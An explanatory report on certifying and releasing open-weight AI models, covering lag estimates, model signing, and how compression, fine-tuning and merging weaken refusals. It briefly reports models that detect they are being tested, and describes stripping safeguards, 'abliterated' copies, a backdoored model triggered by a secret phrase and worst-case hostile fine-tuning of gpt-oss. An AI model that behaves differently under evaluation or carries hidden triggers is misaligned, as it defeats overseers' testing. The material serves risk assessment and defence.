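# Voluntary certification labels and responsible release protocols for open-weight AI models

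## What are open-weight models, certification labels and release protocols?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for the public to download, run and change. Certification labels and release protocols are voluntary ways to address the risks of such models without requiring a government to approve each one. A label is a public mark that sums up what an assessor or the developer has established about a model. A release protocol is a written procedure for deciding whether, when, to whom and on what conditions a developer will release a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared developers and governments in Europe, the United States and China and found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

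### Weights and what comes with them

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights in an order fixed by its architecture, and converts the result into the next piece of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training adjusts billions of weights in small steps until the output becomes useful, and nearly everything the trained model can do depends on them.

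The weights matter more than any other part of a release. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, explains in *AI Openness* (2025) that someone with a model's architecture and weights needs only inference code, the program that runs the model, to use it. Outsiders can write that code themselves or have a chatbot write it. If a developer publishes its code but not the weights, outsiders have to repeat the training, and few have the computing power to do that for an advanced model. Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning, or further training on a modest amount of new material, changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. People also compress models to fit smaller machines, or merge several into one. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative.

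An open release is a set of files on a public site such as Hugging Face. It normally includes the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, a licence, and a model card, a short document describing the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Some developers add a technical report or their training code. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, lists 17 components of a complete release in its Model Openness Framework, including the training datasets, the evaluation code and the code used to prepare the data. The framework's lowest class requires little more than the architecture, the weights and basic documentation under open licences. The highest also requires the raw training data and intermediate versions of the model.

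The licence sets the legal terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT, which AI developers adopted from software, permit almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the attribution and the disclaimer. Other licences forbid certain uses or restrict redistribution. Some developers also limit downloads to applicants who accept terms or pass a check.

Open-source AI is a narrower category than open-weight AI, though its exact requirements are in dispute. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose, with access to what they need to modify it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that this definition requires. Most of what the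 press calls open-source AI is open-weight AI, although some releases include more than weights, such as a national model for which a public consortium in Switzerland also published the data and training code.

People can use a hosted model, by contrast, only through the developer's website or programming interface, so every request passes through machines that the developer controls. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, listed what this control allows in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer can detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all of these options.

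Open-weight and closed models differ in who controls the model. The difference is easy to miss because many people use open-weight models through a website too. Cloud companies download the weights and rent out access. According to the OECD, about 55% of the general-purpose models offered commercially in April 2025 were open-weight. A cloud company can monitor its own customers, but anyone who dislikes that can download the same weights and run them themselves.

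### The benefits claimed for open weights

The main argument for publishing weights is what people can do with their own copy. A hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines, so sensitive records never reach a vendor, and no vendor can change or retire the model once staff depend on it. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models arrive at their outputs, since a programming interface seldom gives them enough information. Independent experts can also more easily look for flaws and check whether a model performs as well as its developer claims. NTIA, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argued in a 2024 report that open weights bring in researchers with fewer resources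 and reduce a few large developers' control of the market. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic, and at $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of similar ability on that test. The OECD adds that the benefits depend on access to computing power, data and skilled people. It leaves the question of how people actually use these models to future research, so much of the case for open weights still consists of argument and example.

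### Who publishes the strongest models, and how far they trail

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. The strongest at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The other prominent Chinese publishers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM series. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. Thinking Machines and Nvidia in the United States and Mistral in France also publish weights. OpenAI's main models are hosted, but it published an open-weight family called GPT-OSS in August 2025.

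Analysts usually measure in time how far open-weight models trail the best hosted models. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first hosted model that scored as high, and count the days between the two. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the hosted frontier of 93 days earlier, and Ergo matched that of 177 days earlier. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. This lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

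People who would certify or restrict open models worry more about particular dangerous skills than about general ability, and the most careful public measurements of such skills concern hacking. AISI used two kinds of test for its July estimate. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, which ranged from what a technically minded novice could do to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

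The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take it over, a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines without help, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that, overall, open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

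AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

The estimate has held up so far. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, AISI found that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched a hosted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on one of these networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to separate the models with so few attempts. Using a different set of cyber tests, the research institute Epoch AI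 estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

Estimates for general ability vary more, and the choice of test seems to explain part of the spread. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. That pattern would make sense if some developers of open models had trained towards the public tests, but it does not prove that they did.

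The difference in ability can be large even when the lag is short. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable hosted models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best hosted models before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. In effect, it is also the time available to decide what tests an open model of that strength should have to pass before release.

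### Certification, and what people confuse with it

NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) adopts a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria." Familiar product certification, such as the safety mark on an electric kettle, has five parts: a defined object, published criteria, an independent assessor, surveillance and withdrawal. The object is a specific model of kettle, and the criteria are a safety standard. A laboratory that the manufacturer does not own tests a sample against the standard. Inspectors later return to the factory to check whether the kettles still match the sample. If they don't, the assessor can withdraw the mark, which gives shops a reason to stop selling the kettle.

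NTIA's definition covers only the object, the criteria and the assessor. For an AI model, the object might be one exact set of weights, or those weights together with the filters and monitoring around them. The choice matters when users can download the weights without the filters. NTIA also holds that responsibility for proving claims about an AI system should continue throughout the system's life, so a single test before release is not enough.

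A label is the mark the public sees, and it may or may not be backed by a certificate. In the European Union, a new refrigerator carries a coloured scale from A to G for its energy use. The manufacturer is responsible for the measurements, and the authorities check some products afterwards. A shopper cannot tell from the letter alone who did the testing.

Most of what a model card contains is the developer's own declaration, like a laptop maker's claim of 18 hours of battery life. The laptop claim may be true, and the company may face legal trouble if it is false, but nobody independent has vouched for it.

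A release protocol resembles the procedure a phone manufacturer follows when it updates an operating system. The manufacturer sends the update to a small share of phones, watches for crashes, and then either widens the release or halts it. The procedure specifies what to check and who decides. It doesn't have to involve outsiders or produce a public label. A developer can follow its protocol fully and still publish a dangerous model if the protocol's requirements are weak.

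A company may not sell a prescription medicine until a regulator has authorised it. For AI, NTIA calls this kind of requirement licensing, or mandatory certification before release, and thinks it impractical to impose on every AI system. Several commenters, including OpenAI, wanted it for the most capable models, while others warned that it would protect large companies from new competitors. NTIA saw some promise in voluntary certification, which could help buyers navigate the market and lead developers to compete on trustworthiness, provided that it was rigorous and independent enough.

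## Why is it hard to certify a model that anyone can copy and change?

A product certificate, such as the one on a kettle, depends on control that the manufacturer keeps after the sale. A developer gives up most of this control when it publishes a model's weights. The published files don't change, and anyone can test them thoroughly. But the copies that people run may differ from those files, and neither the developer nor the assessor can see or recall those copies.

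### What open weights do to each part of certification

A certificate for an open model has to apply to one exact set of weights, but many people run modified versions. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) took a census of small models on Hugging Face and found about 2,700 tagged as derivatives of four originals. The count leaves out untagged derivatives and copies that people changed in private. Organisations often have to decide whether to reuse a derivative without knowing fully how it was made.

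The certification criteria can stay the same for an open-weight model, but the results cover less. A result for a model tested with its filters applies to a hosted service, but not to someone who downloads the weights alone and changes them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) therefore advises developers to assess the range of versions other people might make, as well as the one they release. Concordia AI is an AI safety social enterprise, and the advice applies to Z.ai's own GLM models.

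The certificate holder also loses control over how the model is used. A kettle manufacturer does not control its customers either, but a kettle has few uses. A company that hosts a model can promise to cut off customers who ask for malware, and an auditor can check its records. A developer of open weights can forbid the same use in a licence, but it has no usage records for an auditor to check, and the licence terms may not apply to derivative models.

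A certifier conducting surveillance has almost nothing to observe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it argues that tests before release cannot replace monitoring afterwards, because testers work in controlled settings, a model may answer the same question differently each time, and some models have detected that they were being tested. It divides monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on society, and lists open weights as a barrier in the last. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

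Hosted systems are not easy to monitor either. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted guidelines, and Rao and colleagues note that each database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. Developers often don't know what their customers have built. The workshops left open who should do the monitoring, how often, and how it relates to auditing. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published work but took no measurements, so their report cannot show how much misuse goes unnoticed with hosted or open-weight models. Unlike a developer whose model runs on other people's computers, a company hosting a model has records it could examine.

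Some indirect monitoring of open models is possible, but it can't show what someone does with a copy on a private machine. Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest watching public derivatives, sharing incident reports, and studying abuse of comparable hosted models for patterns that probably occur with downloaded ones too. Developers can also try to build an identifying mark into the weights to recognise derivatives later, though such marks are harder to preserve in an open model.

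Open weights most clearly weaken certification when it has to be withdrawn. An assessor can cancel a certificate and Hugging Face can delete the model's page, but every downloaded copy goes on working. The developer can publish a corrected version, but this helps only the people who choose to install it. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai has no recall procedure for a model found after release to be unacceptably dangerous, and relies instead on responses by the wider ecosystem. Cancelling the certificate may still warn a hospital or bank that is choosing a model, but it has no effect on users who never cared about certification.

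### Tying a certificate to one exact file

Assessors can reliably state which model they tested by giving its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a different file that produces the same string.

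The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, issued a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including the configuration files, and signs the list of hashes with a private key that only the publisher holds. A user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a file since the publisher signed the list.

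IBM signs models in its Granite family this way and tells users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any files before running the check. Google (2025) justified such schemes on its security blog by describing a model as an "uninspectable" collection of weights. A programmer might spot a problem by reading suspicious code, but nobody can tell by looking at a few billion numbers that an attacker has changed some of them.

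An assessor could put the same list of hashes in a certificate, and anyone could then confirm that their copy is the one that passed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a configuration file and training the model to obey every request would both make the files fail this check. The failure shows that the files differ, but not whether or how the model's behaviour differs. Someone who makes a model dangerous can also sign it, so a valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe.

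### One certificate and four derivatives

Suppose an independent laboratory certifies a chat model called Heron. The laboratory gives Heron 1,000 harmful requests, and Heron refuses 980. The certificate records the result, the test settings and the hashes of the model's files.

For anyone who runs those exact files, the certificate proves what the laboratory found, but not that Heron will refuse 98% of harmful requests from real users, who will phrase them differently. The settings also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined two models and 150 fine-tuned versions of them, and found that safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the amount of randomness allowed in the answers. Versions fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings also scored differently when only the random seed changed.

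A volunteer then compresses Heron so that it fits on a laptop. This usually means rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The copy answers ordinary questions nearly as well as the original, and people tend to assume it refuses the same requests.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested that assumption on three small chat models. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts designed to get around its refusals. The compressed copy complied with 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. In a different test, a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original. The third model showed no significant change. The results also depended on the compression software, since a popular alternative format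 of about the same size did not produce these changes in Llama or Qwen. Kaya concludes that each compressed build has to be compared with its original.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports larger losses. It covers six models in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points, so someone who checked only quality would have approved all nine. The popular format that made no difference in Kaya's tests changed refusals by less than three points here. Both studies used models with at most about seven billion weights, far smaller than the ones that worry governments, and larger models may behave differently.

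So the certificate doesn't establish how often the compressed Heron refuses. Findings about what Heron can't do are more likely to hold, since rounding the weights is unlikely to add knowledge. Heron's developer could reduce the problem by publishing a few compressed versions itself and having the laboratory test each one. But this would not cover the versions other people make, and Kaya cites earlier work in which researchers built models that behaved harmlessly until somebody compressed them.

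Next, a tutoring company fine-tunes the compressed copy on a few thousand harmless maths lessons. The company doesn't intend to weaken the model's refusals, but the training may weaken them anyway. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

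The hosted model did no better than the open one, so the weakness is not unique to open weights. However, OpenAI could test every fine-tuned version before letting the customer use it. Meta can't do this because it never sees the versions people make from Llama.

Those two models are now old, and later work has found both larger and smaller effects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the worst-affected model went from complying with almost no harmful requests to complying with 85.7% of them after training on only 100 harmless examples. Average increases are smaller. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.2% to 39.9% in *SafeGene* (2026), across five model families and four tasks, and from 44.5% to 53.8% in *NeST* (2026), across ten fine-tuned models. The tests differ, so the levels are not comparable, but compliance with harmful requests rose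 in each. The choice of training material may explain some of the variation. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals last longer when the new material is less similar to that used in the original safety training.

The damage is often repairable. Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning the model still produced an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it in the final layers. This would explain why a small number of safety examples could restore refusals. The repair method in *NeST* brought the ten models from 53.8% to 0.8%, well below their original level. A tutoring company that knows about the problem can therefore fix its model and pay for a new test, but Heron's certificate doesn't help a company decide whether its model needs fixing.

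Retesting a derivative is also less informative if its maker is dishonest. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions in an ordinary test, and to 63.3% when the instructions contained a secret phrase. An assessor who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

A hobbyist now merges the tutor with a storytelling model that is also certified. Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without further training. The merged model may not be acceptable even if both originals were certified, because abilities do not blend in proportion. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a model trained to refuse with one trained on a classification task. Every merged model kept the refusals but largely lost the ability to classify, because refusal training had changed the weights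 in each layer four to five times as much as classification training had. Safety can be lost in the same way, and the paper cites a 2024 finding that one badly behaved model can compromise a merge with well-behaved ones.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for blending a chat model with its own version from before chat training. In the two models tested, blending worsened scores on a test of toxic language but hardly changed scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that merging of this kind adds no new risk because the blend is at least as safe as the untuned version, which is already public. That may well be right, but the argument does not extend to merges with unrelated models or help a buyer who wants to know whether the merged model refuses as Heron did. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026),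 a survey of the field, calls for separate safety testing of merged models, including deliberate attempts to make them fail.

By this point, Heron's certificate proves only that one claimed ancestor of the merged model passed a test. Users also have to take the hobbyist's word that Heron is an ancestor, because nobody can recover the hash of Heron's files from the merged weights.

Finally, a software firm builds a homework app for schools on the merged model. It adds instructions, a filter on pupils' messages and a log of conversations, all of which affect how the app behaves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing recognition that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. The app may be safer than Heron or much less safe, and Heron's certificate does not show which.

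But certification becomes workable again at this point, because the firm decides which version of the model the app uses, can show an inspector its logs, and can switch the app off. An assessor can certify the app much as they would any hosted service. The new certificate covers only this app, and the merged model remains available to everyone else without the filter.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" stating that the safety properties it describes apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new test results. But the paper acknowledges that a card cannot ensure that a model stays safe after later changes. A card also would not settle who is legally responsible for a derivative.

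### What assessors gain from open weights

Open weights also remove one of the main obstacles to a good audit, the auditor's lack of access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can learn by sending questions to a model with what they can learn from the model itself. An auditor who can only ask questions has to guess which of a practically unlimited number will expose a fault, so finding no harmful answers proves little. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. And the auditor cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

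An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output and use this to search for failures much more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that does not appear in its answers, although methods for this are still immature. Worst-case testing is based on fine-tuning the model, which can reveal dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on hosted models using open ones.

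Other people can also repeat the audit. Kaya tested two models with the randomness turned off, generating 100 replies twice from the same weights, and each pair of replies was identical for both models. A rival laboratory with the same files and settings can therefore check a certificate without the developer's permission. François and colleagues report on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in November 2024. They say that open systems let users keep control of the safety tools and avoid trouble from unexpected model updates. A company can replace a hosted model overnight under the same name, leaving a certificate that describes a model customers can no longer use. It cannot replace a file that someone has already downloaded, so in this respect an open model is better suited to certification than a hosted one.

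This argument is strong, and nothing in the case of Heron refutes it, but it has limits. Casper and colleagues describe how developers of hosted models could give auditors similar access through special interfaces that run the auditor's analysis without handing over the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. When they wrote in January 2024, the outside audits of leading hosted models that they knew of had relied mainly on questions and answers. The advantage of open weights therefore depends partly on how much access hosted developers allow. Even if they allowed more, they would still choose their auditors, whereas anyone can test an open model.

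Besides the weights, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, but most open-weight releases leave out at least the data. Auditors still need to put questions to the model, even with full access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system behaves in practice, which is most of what a school needs to know about the homework app.

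Openness thus helps independent assessors but makes surveillance and withdrawal less effective. A certificate for an open model can rest on better evidence than one for a hosted model, but that evidence covers only a specific set of files, and people will use many modified versions of them.

### Which claims an assessor can certify

An assessor can certify who published a set of files and that nobody has altered them since. It can also certify how those files performed on a test, if the certificate gives the date, settings and marking method. The marking method can change the result a lot. In one of Kaya's tests, an automated judge found harm in an estimated 21% of a model's replies, while Kaya read a sample and put the figure at 38%. The figures differed mostly because Kaya and the judge treated unfinished answers differently.

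Certification can also cover facts about the release, such as whether the documentation is complete, whether outside testers had enough time and access, and whether the developer followed its own release protocol. It can cover the behaviour of a particular derivative or application too, once someone has tested it separately.

No assessor can honestly certify that the copies of an open-weight model in use behave like the one in the laboratory, or that nobody is misusing them. Nor can an assessor certify a promise that future corrections will reach every user or that the developer can withdraw the model. An open-weight developer has no means of keeping such promises, whereas a developer that hosts its model does, even if it might break them.

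Claims about what a model cannot do should survive compression better than claims about what it refuses to do, but fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and it can add new ones. An assessor can certify that a team with stated skills, tools and computing power tried to get a dangerous ability out of the model and failed. The value of that certificate depends on how hard the team tried and on whether someone with more money or better methods could succeed later.

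## What should be tested before weights are published?

Most safety tests send harmful requests to the version of a model its developer plans to release and count the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced such an index on 1 December. The index scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and one of its five parts tests whether models still refuse when faced with common tricks for getting around refusals. These scores help a company choose a chatbot, but people who download a model's weights don't have to use it as released.

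A model's test scores can change greatly after further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss a set of questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. It scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the 20% they used as a baseline for human experts.

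Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A pilot study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to stop refusing requests.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared the dangerous capabilities of models with their safeguards intact and with them removed. It tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew, so testing only the version with safeguards understates the risk most for the largest models.

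Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and deliberately strengthened its dangerous abilities. Testers train the model to stop refusing, train it further in a dangerous field, give it suitable tools, and measure how well it performs. The result is only a lower bound, since a real attacker might do better, but it is a much better estimate of what an attacker could do with the model than a refusal rate is.

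Testers also have to decide which attacker to imitate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on published tricks, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Although ordinary users are by far the most common, the framework recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for every ordinary user to download.

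### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models using OpenAI's own most effective methods.

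OpenAI tested gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas of severe risk tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. It left out the third, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The policy rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

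Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its general ability. The researchers then trained two more versions to perform as well as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in hacking.

For comparison, they used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's hosted model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might achieve by tricking the hosted service. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. The table gives the results for biology.

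| Test | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
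| Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 experts with doctorates | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Varies | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but only by a small margin. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other open models. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

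The hacking results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text, then tested it on a separate set of professional-level puzzles. Training raised its score on the test puzzles by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Other ways of improving the model added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

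According to the paper, the extra training helped so little because the original gpt-oss did not refuse the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The model failed mainly through general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. This is a reason not to apply the result to later models, since a model that was better at long tasks in general would probably also be better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken over an entire simulated network.

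Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The results alone did not determine the model's final risk level, which under OpenAI's policy also depends on likely threats and available safeguards. The case for release was that, even after hostile training, the model was less capable than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High capability level, and added little to what other open models could already do.

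The study has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues point out. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, including finding previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, and they did not try putting back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone who did these things might have got the model to perform better. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real activity, because it would be unethical to build a weapon to measure how much a model helps.

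Another weakness probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was. The researchers gave hostile training to gpt-oss but not to the other open-weight models. If gpt-oss barely leads with that advantage, its lead would presumably shrink if the other models received the same training. The comparison therefore supports the claim of a small added risk, but it cannot show how dangerous the other models would be after such training.

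OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Working with SecureBio reduces this problem for biology, but OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned weights or the training details, for fear of helping attackers. That decision seems right, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly.

### What does a release add to existing risk?

The comparison with other models is one way to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step framework based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find flaws an attacker could exploit, and concluded in February 2024 that open models added little risk.

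The framework starts with threat identification, in which the assessor names the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a category, since writing malware and finding flaws are different activities and need separate analyses. Here the threat is that a lone hacker, a small group or a state-sponsored team uses a model to find exploitable flaws in other people's software.

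The next step is to describe the risk that already exists without open models. Attackers have long had tools that feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and free kits for testing whether a break-in works. They also have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them.

The assessor then lists existing defences. Organisations protect a system with several layers of defence so that one flaw is not enough to compromise it. They run the same flaw-finding tools on their own software, and many pay outsiders who report problems.

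The next step is to examine the evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically. A hosted model would not necessarily have been much safer, because a developer monitoring the requests would struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer doing the same work.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend against the added risk. In this case, the models also help defenders. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular flaw-finding tool, and defenders know their own systems better than an attacker does.

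Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. The conclusion that risk was low depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Almost three years later, that last step is useful because it shows which parts of the analysis to redo. The evidence on marginal risk has changed. In tests, open models can now exploit known software flaws and work through simulated networks, though the tests don't measure how many criminals use these abilities. Defenders with access to the best hosted models still have better tools, but AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind suggests that each advantage lasts only months, which may be too short for many organisations to update their software. On this evidence, the added risk is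 no longer obviously low.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to sexual images that people make of others without their consent, and found considerable marginal risk. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but they could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and someone with no skill could then run the fine-tuned model on a phone or laptop. Safeguards were easy to remove, and there were few good defences.

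Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps of their framework and found six incomplete. In their view, these six could not on their own show an increase in risk, but were not necessarily wrong. They also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits or against the downsides of keeping a model closed, and that it cannot address dangers nobody has thought of. A developer therefore can't rely on it alone to decide whether to release a model.

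Test results can depend on whether a developer compares its model with a search engine, earlier open models or hosted ones. The hosted baseline is the most lenient, because open-weight models usually trail hosted ones and so will usually pass if they only have to avoid exceeding the best hosted model. OpenAI's baseline, a non-refusing version of o3, also represented an attacker who always gets round the hosted safeguards. That is a fair way to estimate the most an attacker could get from a hosted model, but using it as a baseline ignores the developer's ability to cut off access to a hosted model, which it loses once weights are published.

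### Small increases add up

A series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adopts the idea of marginal risk, warns of this, as do Wallace and colleagues.

Suppose that risk could be measured on a single scale, that today's best open model has a risk of 100, and that each new release is 5% riskier than the one before. The tenth release would then have a risk of 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. Each of the ten developers could truthfully report an increase of only 5%, even though the total had risen by 63%. If society could tolerate a risk of up to 150, the ninth release would exceed that limit, but its developer's comparison with the eighth would not show this.

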